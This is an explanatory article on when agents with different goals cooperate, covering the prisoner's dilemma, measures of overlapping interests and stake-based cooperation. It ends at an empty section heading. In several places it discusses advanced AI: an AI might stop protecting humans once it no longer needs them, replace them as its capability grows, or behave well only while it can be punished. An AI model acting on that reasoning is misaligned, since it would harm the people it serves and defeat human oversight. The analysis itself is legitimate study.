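# When agents with different goals cooperate: overlapping interests and the effect of greater intelligence

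## What it means for agents with different goals to cooperate

Researchers who study cooperation try to explain when agents that want different things act in ways that leave all of them better off than if each pursued its own immediate advantage. Economists, biologists and political scientists have worked on this question for decades, mostly using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. AI researchers have joined them because AI systems now act alongside many other agents. The same few concepts apply to two villages that fish one lake, a firm and its workforce, two armed states, or humanity and an advanced AI.

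In this literature, an agent is anything that acts as if it had goals. Its *payoff* is a number for how well an outcome meets those goals. For example, a village that wants fish and gets 100 has a payoff of 100. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) infers a party's preferences from what it reliably does, which leaves open whether an AI system has any inner life.

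Two agents are *coupled* when each one's results depend on the other's actions as well as its own. The two villages are coupled, even if they never speak to each other, because any fish one village catches is no longer available to the other.

Coupling makes behaviour hard to predict because each agent's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The usual approach is to look for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. In 1951, the mathematician John Nash suggested equilibrium as a general solution for games, as Myerson (2009) recounts in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*.

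An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it. The test is whether there is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that leaves at least one agent better off and none worse off. For example, two nurses make a Pareto improvement when they swap shifts so that each gets the hours she prefers.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard example of a bad equilibrium is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

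| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore does better by defecting either way. The same reasoning applies to B, so both defect and get 1 each, which is the only equilibrium. Mutual cooperation, at 3 each, would be a Pareto improvement, but it isn't stable, because either player could then gain 2 by defecting alone. A situation in which each does best by not cooperating, yet all do worse if none cooperates than if all do, is called a *social dilemma*.

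*Institutional AI (2026)*, a paper on governing groups of AI agents, describes mixed-motive games in general as having this gap between the equilibrium and the best joint result. That description is too broad. The psychologists Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer sorted the simplest two-player games into ten categories in 1966. According to *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives (2025)*, the prisoner's dilemma is the only game in its category, which is for games with a stable outcome that both players would trade for another. Many games with partly conflicting interests have several equilibria where no other outcome would be better for both players, but the players disagree about which equilibrium to choose. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore better treated as a severe test of cooperation than as the typical case.

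### What each side has without a deal

In the table, the players can neither leave nor bargain. Once they can do either, three more quantities matter, and people often confuse them.

Suppose a village has a lake to itself and catches 100 fish a day. Then a second village arrives. Those 100 fish a day are the first village's *no-interaction baseline*, what it would have if the two had never met. Its *outside option* is what it can get by leaving the relationship, say 70 fish a day from a smaller lake nearby. Its *disagreement point* is what it ends up with if bargaining fails, including any harm the other side does in response. If the newcomers would burn half its boats as it left, its disagreement point might be 35 fish a day.

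Suppose a village catches 100 fish a day until newcomers arrive, after which it would get only 35 without a deal. The newcomers could get 90 elsewhere, and the two villages could catch 200 by working together. Their outside options (what each would get without a deal) add up to 125, so the *surplus* from working together is 75. The newcomers offer the first village 50 fish a day and keep 150. The first village accepts because 50 is more than 35. The deal is inside the bargaining range (the set of deals that both prefer to no deal) and nobody fights, but the first village has half of what it had before the newcomers came.

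Much of Mohseni's argument depends on this gap. In bargaining theory, each party is guaranteed only its disagreement point, which need not match what it had before the other appeared. Both sides can therefore agree to a deal even if they did not both gain from knowing each other. The baseline for measuring that gain is harder to define when one party made the other, since an AI that had never met humans would not exist. Mohseni therefore defines it as what the AI would achieve with all the resources and no human contribution. Mohseni does not claim that this baseline is the right moral standard. A deal could leave both sides above it and still be unfair under a theory of fair division.

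*Conflict* is costly action against another agent that leaves both worse off than some available agreement would, such as one village burning another's boats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more widely, for any wasteful outcome between agents whose goals partly differ. By that definition, two villages that overfish a shared lake are in conflict. By the narrower definition, they have failed to cooperate but are not in conflict, because neither has attacked the other.

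### From identical interests to opposed ones

How much agents can cooperate depends on their *overlap of interests*, the extent to which outcomes that are better for one are also better for the other. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) illustrated the range of possible overlap in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, with a puzzle about Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty. The two are on separate trains, out of contact, and each must choose whether to get off at the next station.

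In one version of the game, Holmes wins a prize if he and Moriarty get off at different stations, and Moriarty wins it if they get off at the same one. Whatever helps one hurts the other, as in chess. In another version, both win if they get off at the same station, whichever it is, so their interests are identical, like those of teammates at charades. In a third, intermediate version, both win only if they meet, but Holmes wins more at one station and Moriarty wins more at another. Schelling called this third kind a *mixed-motive* game. "Mixed" refers to the players' relationship, which is part partnership and part rivalry, rather than to any uncertainty about what each wants.

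There is a simple picture of this. Plot every possible outcome as a point, with one player's payoff running across and the other's running up. Under pure opposition all the points lie on a line that slopes down, and under identical interests they lie on a line that slopes up. In a mixed game at least one pair of points slopes each way. (The next section takes up how to put a number on the overlap.)

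Agents with identical interests can still fail to coordinate. In the chess-like version, Holmes can flip a coin so that Moriarty can only guess his choice. In the charades-like version, both want to choose the same station, so a coin flip would work against them. They need a shared clue, such as one station being obviously more prominent. Hammond and colleagues studied this problem in a small experiment with copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. They trained one copy on American driving rules, under which cars pull right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which cars pull left. Although both copies had the goal of letting the ambulance through, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

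Agents that want the same thing can still have opposed interests, as when two runners both want the gold medal. Hammond and colleagues use "common interest" only for agents that rank all outcomes the same way. They note that even teammates rarely do, since each may care who scores the winning point.

Pure opposition is also rare. Schelling pointed out that it disappears as soon as one player can threaten damage or offer compensation, because then there are outcomes that both would rather avoid or both would accept. Even players who rank the outcomes in exactly opposite order can sometimes benefit from a deal. Suppose two players can end up with 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 6 and 6. Both would prefer the 6 to a coin toss between the extremes, which is worth 5 to each on average. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) observes that a third player usually gives some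 pair a reason to work together, if only against the third.

If two players have two choices each and never rank two outcomes equally, there are 78 possible games, or 144 if it matters which player is which. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) reports that the players share a favourite outcome in 21 of the 78 and disagree about the best outcome in the other 57, or 73 per cent. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (Gao and Ventresca, 2026) cites a figure of 80.6 per cent for mixed-motive games under another taxonomy. The figures depend on the definition used, because players can share a favourite outcome and still have reason to worry about each other's choices. Two hunters may both most want to catch a stag together, for example, while each fears going hungry if the other leaves to chase a hare.

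These counts are weak evidence about the world because real payoffs are not distributed at random. Everyday cases are better evidence that most real dealings involve both shared and conflicting interests. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, a course page, mentions families, sports teams and workplaces, where people's goals only partly align. *Coopetition-Gym v1 (2026)*, a set of test games for learning agents, adds supply chains, joint ventures and licensing deals, and treats the balance between cooperation and competition as continuous. Even enemies at war usually share an interest in avoiding mutual destruction. The background paper for the 2005 economics Nobel Prize, which Schelling shared with Robert Aumann, credits Schelling with showing that many familiar social interactions combine common and conflicting interests.

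### Three reasons to cooperate

When agents' interests partly overlap and partly conflict, an agent may cooperate out of *goodwill*, because of outside *enforcement*, or out of *interest* in what cooperation brings. The prisoner's dilemma shows how strong each of these reasons must be to produce cooperation.

Goodwill is weight that an agent puts on another's payoff for its own sake. Let A add to its own payoff a fraction *w* of B's. If B cooperates, A now values cooperating at 3 + 3*w* and defecting at 5, so A cooperates once *w* passes 2/3. If B defects, A compares 5*w* with 1 + *w*, and a weight above 1/4 is enough. A therefore has to care about B at least two-thirds as much as about itself before cooperation is the better choice whatever B does. (This assumes that the two payoffs share a common scale, which is a large assumption between a person and a machine.)

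Enforcement changes the payoffs without changing what A cares about. A court that fines every defector more than 2 points makes defection the worse choice in both columns. *Institutional AI* recommends this kind of remedy for AI agents, using institutions to change what each agent stands to gain.

In a single round of this game, self-interest gives A no reason to cooperate. When self-interest does support cooperation, the reason must lie outside those four cells. For example, the two may expect to meet again, one may be unable to survive without the other or replace it, or using force may lose more than it gains.

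From here on, the main subject is cooperation from self-interest, the kind that remains possible when agents do not care about each other and no authority stands over them. Immanuel Kant gave the classic statement of it in his 1795 essay *Toward Perpetual Peace*. Others had said that a republic would need a nation of angels. Kant replied that organising a state is possible "even for a race of devils, as long as they can think". Each devil wants general laws for his own preservation but is secretly inclined to exempt himself, much like a player in the prisoner's dilemma. The task is to design a constitution under which the devils, without becoming morally better, check one another's selfish aims and so behave in public as though they had none.

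Kant asserts, but does not prove, that this problem must have a solution. Self-interest explains why his devils would want a constitution, but they also depend on it to enforce their compliance, which it does by setting each one's power against another's. This seems harder when one devil is much stronger than the rest. Kant takes up this worry later in the essay, where he writes that a ruler who has power will not let the people prescribe laws to him, and that a continent that feels superior to another will not pass up a chance to rob or conquer it.

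Hopes about advanced AI can be grouped in the same way. Mohseni quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who appeals to interest when he says that people keep bargaining power while they "remain indispensable for value creation". The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to stay subservient because humans set its goals. The economist Robin Hanson relies mainly on enforcement, through law that all parties accept. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton appeals to goodwill, since he thinks an AI will replace humans unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby.

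### Two questions about capability

*Capability* is how well an agent achieves its goals, whatever they are. It includes foresight, productive power and fighting power, and these can have opposing effects. If the newcomers at the lake become better fishers, there is more to share, but if they become better armed, the first village's disagreement point drops below 35 and the village will accept worse terms.

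Greater capability could change what an agent does while its goals stay fixed, or it could change the goals themselves. These two possibilities are easy to confuse. Someone who expects a very intelligent AI to be peaceful might mean that it will see how much it gains from trade with humans, or that it will come to care about them. The two predictions need different evidence.

Mohseni's model treats an AI's capability and its goals as separate parameters. κ is how much the AI achieves with each unit of resources, and α is how much weight it gives to human payoffs relative to its own goal. Raising κ does not change α, so the model can show what a more capable AI would do with given goals, but not whether capability tends to improve goals. Research fields divide in a similar way. Dafoe and colleagues describe work on cooperation as taking agents' basic preferences as given, while work on AI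 alignment tries to make a machine's preferences match what humans intend. Fully successful alignment would give the human and the machine purely common interests.

When agents' goals are fixed, the effect of greater intelligence depends on the situation. Hammond and colleagues expect greater capability to fix many failures between agents that want the same thing, because such agents mostly lack good communication and accurate models of one another. Where goals differ, they think greater capability could make outcomes worse. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, for example, a confused player might cooperate by mistake, while a more capable one will notice that it does better by defecting. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing that a superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative if its designers have trained it to treat the world as a fixed source of feedback. They object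 to the training more than to the intelligence, because such a system has not practiced settling on one of several ways to cooperate with others who are also adjusting.

It is harder to test whether capability changes goals, because good behaviour looks much the same from outside whatever motivates it. Kant's devils pass for good citizens as long as the constitution holds. An observer could tell them from people with real goodwill only by watching what they do once cooperation no longer benefits them and nobody can punish them.

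## How to measure the overlap of interests

Measuring the overlap of interests as a number would let researchers compare situations and check whether more overlap leads to more cooperation. Researchers have proposed several measures, which give very different values for the prisoner's dilemma. Some capture how closely the agents' payoffs rise and fall together, while others capture how compatible their incentives are.

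### Correlation between payoffs

The simplest measure is the correlation between the two agents' payoffs across all possible outcomes. It is 1 if the payoffs always rise and fall together in proportion, −1 if one always falls in proportion as the other rises, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

In the four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma, A gets 3, 0, 5 and 1 while B gets 3, 5, 0 and 1. Each player's average is 2.25. To find the correlation, we multiply A's difference from its average by B's in each outcome and add up the four products, which gives −10.25. We then divide by the sum of the squared differences, which is 14.75 for either player, to get about −0.69.

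By this measure, the players' interests are mostly opposed, even though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The two outcomes in which one player exploits the other lower the measure because the players' payoffs are furthest apart in them.

In *Harmony of Games in Normal Form*, Zizzo calls the overlap of players' interests *game harmony*. Harmony is complete in pure coordination games and absent when interests are purely opposed.

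### An index for the prisoner's dilemma

Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah, who ran experiments on the prisoner's dilemma in the 1960s, labelled its payoffs with letters that are still standard. R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P the punishment for mutual defection (1), T the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5), and S the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector (0). In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. Rapoport and Chammah also required 2R > T + S, so that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating every time.

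One index of overlap in the prisoner's dilemma is (R − P)/(T − S). The numerator is what each player gains when both cooperate instead of both defecting, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff for exploiting the other player and the payoff for being exploited. With the standard payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the index is (3 − 1)/(5 − 0) = 0.4. It always lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value should mean more cooperation.

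*Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016) reports an experiment with four versions of the game that differed only in R. Each participant played once, so nobody had future dealings to protect. The share who cooperated rose from 23 to 60 per cent as R, and with it the index, increased. Standard theory predicts no cooperation in any version. Participants also expected more cooperation from others when R was higher, and their expectations were close to the true rates.

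This experiment cannot show which measure is right, because raising R changes several of them at once. Raising R from 3 to 4 in the standard table increases the index from 0.4 to 0.6 and the correlation from −0.69 to −0.47. The total that the players can earn together also rises, and the paper's title attributes the result to this increase.

Harmony measures have the advantage of also applying to other games. *Game harmony as a predictor of cooperation in 2 x 2 games* reports an experiment that included the prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, a coordination game and three trust games. Simple measures computed from the payoffs explained two-thirds or more of the variation in average cooperation between games. In *Perceived harmony, similarity and cooperation in 2 x 2 games*, Zizzo and Tan separated the data by experiment, country and how much participants had already learned, and the figure fell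 to around half. That is still a lot for measures that ignore everything about the players. But these results are for averages over many people, and the measures are a much weaker guide to what any one pair will do.

### Splitting a game into shared and opposed parts

Any two-player game is the sum of a game in which the players have identical interests and a game in which one's gain is exactly the other's loss (a *zero-sum* game). If A and B stand for the two players' payoffs in some outcome, the common part is C = (A + B)/2 and the opposed part is D = (A − B)/2. Player A gets C + D, and player B gets C − D. For the prisoner's dilemma the two parts are:

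| **Common part, C** | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3 | 2.5 |
| **A defects** | 2.5 | 1 |

| **Opposed part, D** | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 0 | −2.5 |
| **A defects** | 2.5 | 0 |

The temptation to defect comes from the opposed part, D. When A defects on a cooperator, it gains 2.5 in D and loses 0.5 in the common part, C, for a net gain of 2. Both players would defect if D were the whole game, but if C were, each would cooperate whatever the other did.

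These tables give both of the earlier measures. The entries of C span 2 points (from 1 to 3) and those of D span 5 (from −2.5 to 2.5), and the ratio of these spans, 2/5, is the Rapoport-Chammah index. The common part accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation in each player's payoff and the opposed part for about 85 per cent. Subtracting the second share from the first gives the correlation, about −0.7.

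In 2009 Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai used this split to define the *coco value*, short for "cooperative-competitive". As Rong and Halpern (2018), in *Cooperative Equilibrium*, explain, the calculation has three steps:

1. Find the largest entry of C, which is the most that each player could get if they worked as a team and split the proceeds equally. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 3.
2. Find what A gets when both players play the zero-sum game D as well as possible. A can guarantee itself 0 by defecting, and B can hold A to 0 by defecting, so the answer is 0.
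3. Give A the sum of the two numbers and B the difference. Each player gets 3.

To carry this out, the players choose the actions that earn the most in total, and then one pays the other to correct the division. They never play the opposed game, D, but it measures their bargaining strength, so a player who would do well in it gets a larger share.

The coco value assumes that the players can make a binding deal and pay each other, and that a dollar is worth the same to both. It is therefore a standard for what two agents could achieve with enforcement, but weak evidence of whether they would achieve it without enforcement. However, Rong and Halpern found that it often matches their own solution, which they designed to predict when people cooperate, for example in the prisoner's dilemma.

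### Splitting the incentives instead

Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, object that the split into C and D mixes up what agents want with what they can influence. In one of their examples, each player gets 1 from its first option and −1 from its second, and neither player's choice affects the other's payoff. Yet the split gives the game a common part and an opposed part of equal size.

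Their alternative looks only at what a player gains by switching its own action. It has three parts:

- The *nonstrategic* part is whatever a player receives because of the other's choice and cannot change by its own.
- The *potential* part covers incentives that fit together as if all players were climbing the same hill. There is a single function, the potential, that rises by exactly what a player gains whenever that player switches to something better.
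- The *harmonic* part covers incentives that go round in circles. In matching pennies, one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ, so at every outcome somebody wants to switch.

Candogan and colleagues prefer this split because each part has a distinct effect on how people play, and because changing something that no player's choice depends on doesn't change the potential or harmonic parts. They describe the potential part as equivalent to a game of common interest and the harmonic part as the conflict between the players.

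The formula for splitting a game into potential and harmonic parts gives the prisoner's dilemma a harmonic part of zero. By this measure the game contains no conflict of interest, even though it is game theory's most famous example of one. The potential is 0 if both players cooperate, 2 if one defects and 3 if both do. Each player therefore raises the same potential by switching to defection, and it is highest when both defect.

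A small change to the game can make the players' interests identical without changing their incentives. Suppose an outsider gives A 5 extra points whenever B defects, and gives B 5 extra whenever A defects. Neither player can affect its own bonus, so defecting still gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. But both players now get 3 points if they both cooperate, 5 if exactly one defects and 6 if both defect. The correlation between their payoffs rises from −0.69 to 1, and mutual defection becomes the best outcome for both.

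Candogan and colleagues prove that, in any game, one can change the nonstrategic part alone so that the equilibria in which nobody randomises are exactly the outcomes that allow no Pareto improvement. We therefore cannot tell from incentives alone whether an equilibrium is good or bad for the players.

Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, identify games that have the same incentives as some game of identical interests and also the same incentives as some zero-sum game. The prisoner's dilemma would be such a game if T were 4 instead of 5, because defecting would then gain a player exactly 1 whatever the other player did.

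The potential and harmonic split helps predict whether play will settle down, since several common ways of adjusting to an opponent lead to an equilibrium in potential games. But it leaves out the most important part of overlap, how much each agent's choice helps or hurts the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the harm a player does to the other by defecting is in the nonstrategic part.

### Units, and outcomes that nobody chooses

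Both splits depend on the units used for the payoffs. Suppose B's payoffs are measured in units half the size, so that they become 6, 10, 0 and 2. B's preferences, the correlation and the Rapoport-Chammah index all stay the same. But the largest entry of C is now 5, in the outcome where A cooperates and B defects, so under the coco value the players should choose that outcome and B should then pay A 4.5 of its 10 points. The harmonic part, previously zero, is now an eighth of a point in every cell.

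If the payoffs are dollars, this is appropriate, because a deal worth 10 dollars in total is better than one worth 9. If the payoffs are levels of satisfaction or scores on two unrelated goals, there may be no correct choice of units.

Correlation avoids that problem, but it counts every outcome equally, including those that no sensible agent would bring about. Suppose A has a third option that loses both players 100 points whatever B does. A would never choose it in a single round, since either of its other options is better, so both players still defect. But the correlation rises from −0.69 to more than 0.99, because the players now share a very strong interest in avoiding the 100-point loss. Two nuclear powers could have almost perfectly correlated payoffs for this reason and still compete hard over everything short of war.

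### Nearly aligned agents with only a bad equilibrium

Agents whose interests overlap a lot can still reach a bad outcome, even when every option is reasonable. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two AI agents that provide a service together. Each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7 for its part, and the service is only as good as the worse part. Humanity and both agents want the overall quality to be high, but an agent also gets a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower level, or 2 if the levels are equal. The table shows the three highest levels, with agent A's payoff first.

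| | B chooses 7 | B chooses 6 | B chooses 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A chooses 7** | 9, 9 | 6, 10 | 5, 9 |
| **A chooses 6** | 10, 6 | 8, 8 | 5, 9 |
| **A chooses 5** | 9, 5 | 9, 5 | 7, 7 |

If both choose 7, each gets 9. A can then get 10 by dropping to 6, since the service loses one point of quality but A's bonus rises by two. That leaves B with 6, so B does best by dropping to 5, which gives it 9. The same reasoning applies at every level above 0, so the agents keep undercutting each other until both choose 0. Each then gets 2, and neither can gain by choosing a higher level alone. This is the only equilibrium, and it is the worst possible result for humanity.

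Conitzer and Oesterheld call these agents almost perfectly aligned because the two payoffs in any cell are never more than 4 apart. With only eight levels, this overstates the alignment, since the correlation between the payoffs is about zero, but they note that adding levels brings the alignment arbitrarily close to perfect. With levels from 0 to 100 and the same bonus, the correlation is about 0.99. The agents could get 102 each, but the only equilibrium still gives them 2 each.

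The overlap fails to help because an agent at 100 is choosing between 100 and 99, not between 100 and 0, and in that choice the bonus matters more than the quality. If the bonus were 1 instead of 4, an agent would lose half a point by undercutting, and both agents could stay at 100. Cooperation therefore depends on how far the agents' interests overlap in the choices they actually face, one step at a time.

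This game is a version of the *traveler's dilemma*, in which an airline asks two travellers to name the value of identical lost or damaged luggage and rewards the one who names less. People do not play it as theory predicts. Rong and Halpern recount an experiment in which 51 members of the Game Theory Society submitted an entry between 2 and 100 dollars. Only 3 chose the equilibrium of 2, while 37 chose 90 or more. Against the whole field, 97 did best and 2 did about the worst.

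Clever agents will therefore not necessarily fall into the trap. These experts knew the argument for 2, and most of them expected others not to follow it. But Conitzer and Oesterheld say typical learning algorithms that adjust only to improve their own payoff would converge on the bad equilibrium. An agent that is better at finding small private gains will reach that equilibrium more reliably, unless it can also see where the undercutting leads and has a way to stop it, such as an enforceable deal or the prospect of repeated play.

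### Recognising how much interests overlap

Agents with different final goals can still gain by cooperating for part of the way. Shedlezki and Agmon (2026), in *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs*, analyse two travellers who have separate destinations and each care only about their own arrival, but who can save time by passing certain points together. Shedlezki and Agmon prove that any stable plan with cooperation has a single shared stretch, with each traveller going its own way before and after. If the two part and later meet again to cooperate, the plan is not stable, because at least one of them could gain by changing its route.

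Those travellers know each other's destinations, but an agent often has to work out how far its goals overlap with a partner's before it can decide whether to cooperate. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, trained AI agents to do this in two simple grid worlds. In one, an agent could earn 1 point by meeting its partner at a corner they both valued, or 0.2 by going alone to the centre. In the other, agents collected fruit, some of which needed two agents to pick it. The partner shared all, some or none of the agent's goals, and the agent saw a slightly noisy signal of what the partner wanted.

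The researchers compared standard reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), two methods that also model the partner, and their own new method, GRILL. GRILL learns which goal to pursue separately from how to reach it. They trained each method 20 times and tested every trained agent on 1,000 episodes at each level of overlap.

In the corner game, agents cooperated too much when they shared no goals with the partner. With every method, the agent sometimes waited at a corner where the partner had no reason to come. The agent with standard training went to the centre, the only sensible choice, less than 30 per cent of the time. When some or all goals overlapped, the agents cooperated somewhat less than they should have, though this hurt their results only slightly.

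The fruit game was harder. Agents using the three existing methods again cooperated too much with no overlap and too little with full overlap, and they made both mistakes when overlap was partial. They also spent time on fruit that was worth nothing to them. Agents using GRILL almost never attempted cooperation that had no chance of working, and they chose worthwhile goals more than 90 per cent of the time. But they missed chances for beneficial cooperation slightly more often than the other agents did.

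Learning to predict the partner's actions helped GRILL most when the overlap of interests was hard to see. The version that did this earned 5.5 per cent more than the basic version when the signal of the partner's goals was clear, 95 per cent more when the signal was very noisy, and 143 per cent more when there was no signal.

In these worlds an agent could never gain by betraying its partner, so all the failures were errors that better judgement would fix. Better judgement alone would not fix the service game, because an agent there still gains by undercutting the other, although both can see exactly how far their interests overlap.

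## When each agent needs the other to survive

Two climbers on one rope depend on each other to survive, because each may die if the other falls. When each agent's continued existence depends on the other's, they have *shared persistence*. The agents in the service game at the end of the last section, which kept undercutting each other, did not have it. An agent's *stake* is how much it loses if it loses its partner. A large enough stake gives even a completely selfish agent a reason to help its partner.

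### What a partner's survival is worth

Suppose an agent earns 1 for every period it survives, and its chance of surviving each period is 0.9 with its partner and 0.5 alone. An agent with a survival chance of *p* can expect to live through *p*/(1 − *p*) more periods. That is 9 periods with the partner and 1 without, so its stake in the partner is the difference, 8.

Now something threatens the partner, and the agent can give up 1 unit of payoff to raise the partner's chance of survival by 0.2. Helping is worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 to the agent, more than it gives up, so it helps. It would do so even if the partner never found out, because it benefits from the partner being alive.

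This calculation assumes that the partner will live a long time if it survives the danger. If the partner also has a 0.1 chance of dying in each later period, an agent that starts out with the partner can expect to survive only about 5.2 more periods. Its stake falls to 4.2, and the same help is worth 0.84, less than the agent loses by giving it. The agent gains from the rescue only if the partner's later chance of survival is above about 0.93 per period.

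Greater capability can raise or lower an agent's stake. If the agent's chance of surviving alone rises from 0.5 to 0.85, its stake falls from 8 to 3.3 and helping is no longer worthwhile. Similarly, an AI system that needs humans to restart it after a failure loses that reason to protect them once it can restart itself. But if the agent's chance of surviving beside its partner rises from 0.9 to 0.95, its stake rises to 18. Foresight also matters, because most of the benefit comes late. An agent that looks ten periods ahead puts its stake at 4.9 and doesn't help, while one that looks eleven periods ahead puts it at 5.2 and does.

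### The stake rule and Hamilton's rule

William Hamilton proposed in 1964 that evolution favours animals helping their relatives when *r* × *b* > *c*, where *b* is the relative's gain in reproductive success, *c* is the helper's loss, and *r* is how closely the two are related (one half for full siblings). Such helping can evolve because relatives share genes.

*Principles of cooperation across systems* (Aktipis, 2015) explains that in 2005 the biologist Gilbert Roberts replaced relatedness with the helper's stake in the recipient. Help is then worthwhile when *s* × *b* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the recipient, *c* is the cost to the helper, and the stake *s* is how much the helper gains for each unit the recipient gains. Suppose that staying alive is worth 20 to the partner in the first example. The help is then worth 4 to the partner and 1.6 to the agent, so *s* is 0.4, and the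 agent should treat this unrelated partner almost as it would treat a sibling.

The two rules look alike, but a stake can change quickly, whereas relatedness is fixed at birth. A stake can also be greater than 1, which Aktipis suggests may happen when an animal is too old to reproduce. It can be negative if the two individuals are competitors.

*Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (Barclay, 2025) describes another difference between stake and kinship. An agent has a stake in its partner's ability to keep cooperating, but not in the partner's reproduction. A brother's extra children count in favour of helping him under Hamilton's rule, whereas a partner's extra children or income count under the stake rule only if they make the partner more useful.

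Aktipis also rewrites the rule in terms of need. If the recipient needs something *d* times as much as the giver does, the giver benefits from giving it away when *s* > 1/*d*. For example, if a freezing partner needs a blanket ten times as much as its owner does, the owner benefits from giving it away at any stake above 0.1.

### How cooperation creates a stake

An agent can gain a stake in a partner just by cooperating with it. *Reciprocity creates a stake in one's partner* (Barclay, 2020) shows this with two mathematical models in which organisms play the prisoner's dilemma and can also help keep their partners alive and well.

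The basic calculation starts with two partners who cooperate as long as the other does. In each round, an organism pays *c* to give its partner *b*, so mutual cooperation earns each of them *b* − *c*. After any round there is a probability *w* of another with the same partner, which means that the pair can expect 1/(1 − *w*) rounds, including the current one. An organism without a partner earns nothing. If one partner is about to die, and the other can save it by paying a one-time cost *a*, doing so pays when

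(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *a*.

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the partner is worth 20 if *w* = 0.9 and 4 if *w* = 0.5. The value of help is proportional to how much it raises the partner's chance of survival, so help that raises it by 0.2 is worth 4 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

In both 2020 models, organisms that helped a cooperative partner did better than those that did not, even when the help was anonymous. "Machiavellian" cooperators, who defected whenever they were anonymous, did worse because their partners became incapacitated.

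This mechanism reinforces cooperation but cannot start it. In the model, a partner that always defects is worth nothing, so an agent never benefits from saving it. A partner that is easy to replace is also worth less.

An agent can have reason to help a partner that does not intend to benefit it or even notice the help. Barclay gives the example of a tree whose leaves serve the tree itself but also shade the animals below. Those animals have a stake in the tree's survival, although it cannot reward them for protecting it.

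When two agents can help each other, their stakes in each other's survival can reinforce each other. UCSB's evolutionary psychology page *Is there something more to friendship than reciprocity?* describes how this happens between friends. If a friend has a stake in your survival, they are one of the few people who would rescue you, so you gain a stake in theirs. Your stake then makes you more valuable to them.

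### Games in which the payoff is survival

In Barclay's basic calculation, an organism loses future income when its partner dies, but its own life is not in danger. In 1988, Ilan Eshel and Daphna Weinshall introduced a game in which the payoffs are chances of survival. Two partners face danger repeatedly. Each one's chance of surviving depends on what both do, and if one dies, the other may have to go on alone. *A two-player iterated survival game* (Wakeley and Nowak, 2018) describes this game and some of its successors.

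Eshel and Weinshall treated the partners' chances of survival in each round as independent. In 2001 Eshel and Avner Shaked made the model more general, so that the chance that both survive can be higher or lower than independence would imply.

An agent that does better with a partner than alone can benefit from tying its survival to its partner's. Suppose each partner has a 0.8 chance of surviving the night, after which the future is worth 9 to a survivor with a partner and 1 to a survivor alone. If the chances are independent, an agent survives with its partner 64 per cent of the time and alone 16 per cent of the time, so its prospects are worth 0.64 × 9 + 0.16 × 1 = 5.92. If the two always live or die together, each agent's chance of surviving the night is still 0.8, but its prospects are worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2.

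In Wakeley and Nowak's model, shared danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game where cooperation is the better choice. Each agent always cooperates or always defects, so neither can punish the other or return a favour. In one of their examples, an agent left alone has a 30 per cent chance of surviving each night. The table uses their formulas to give an agent's chance of surviving journeys of different lengths.

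| Nights | Cooperator with a cooperator | Defector with a cooperator | Cooperator with a defector | Defector with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| 3 | 37% | 35% | 19% | 22% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 0.5% | 0.26% | 0.17% |

For one night, defecting is safer whatever the partner does. Over three nights, an agent with a cooperative partner does better by cooperating. Over five or more nights, cooperating is better whatever the partner does. Defecting improves an agent's own chances each night but makes its partner more likely to die and leave it to face the remaining nights alone.

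Wakeley and Nowak prove that cooperation wins in a long enough game if two cooperators are more likely to both survive a night than any other pair is, and more likely than a lone agent is to survive it. In the example, two cooperators both survive the night 64 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a mixed pair and 49 per cent for two defectors.

This result may not hold if the agents depend less on each other. If a lone agent's chance of surviving a night were 80 per cent instead of 30, defecting would be the better choice no matter how long the journey was.

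The model predicts which type of agent will spread through a population as the other dies out; the agents do not choose their behaviour. But an agent that could calculate would reach the same answers, defecting when it faces a single night and cooperating when it faces ten. More foresight would therefore make it more cooperative here, unlike in the single-round prisoner's dilemma.

### Evidence from people

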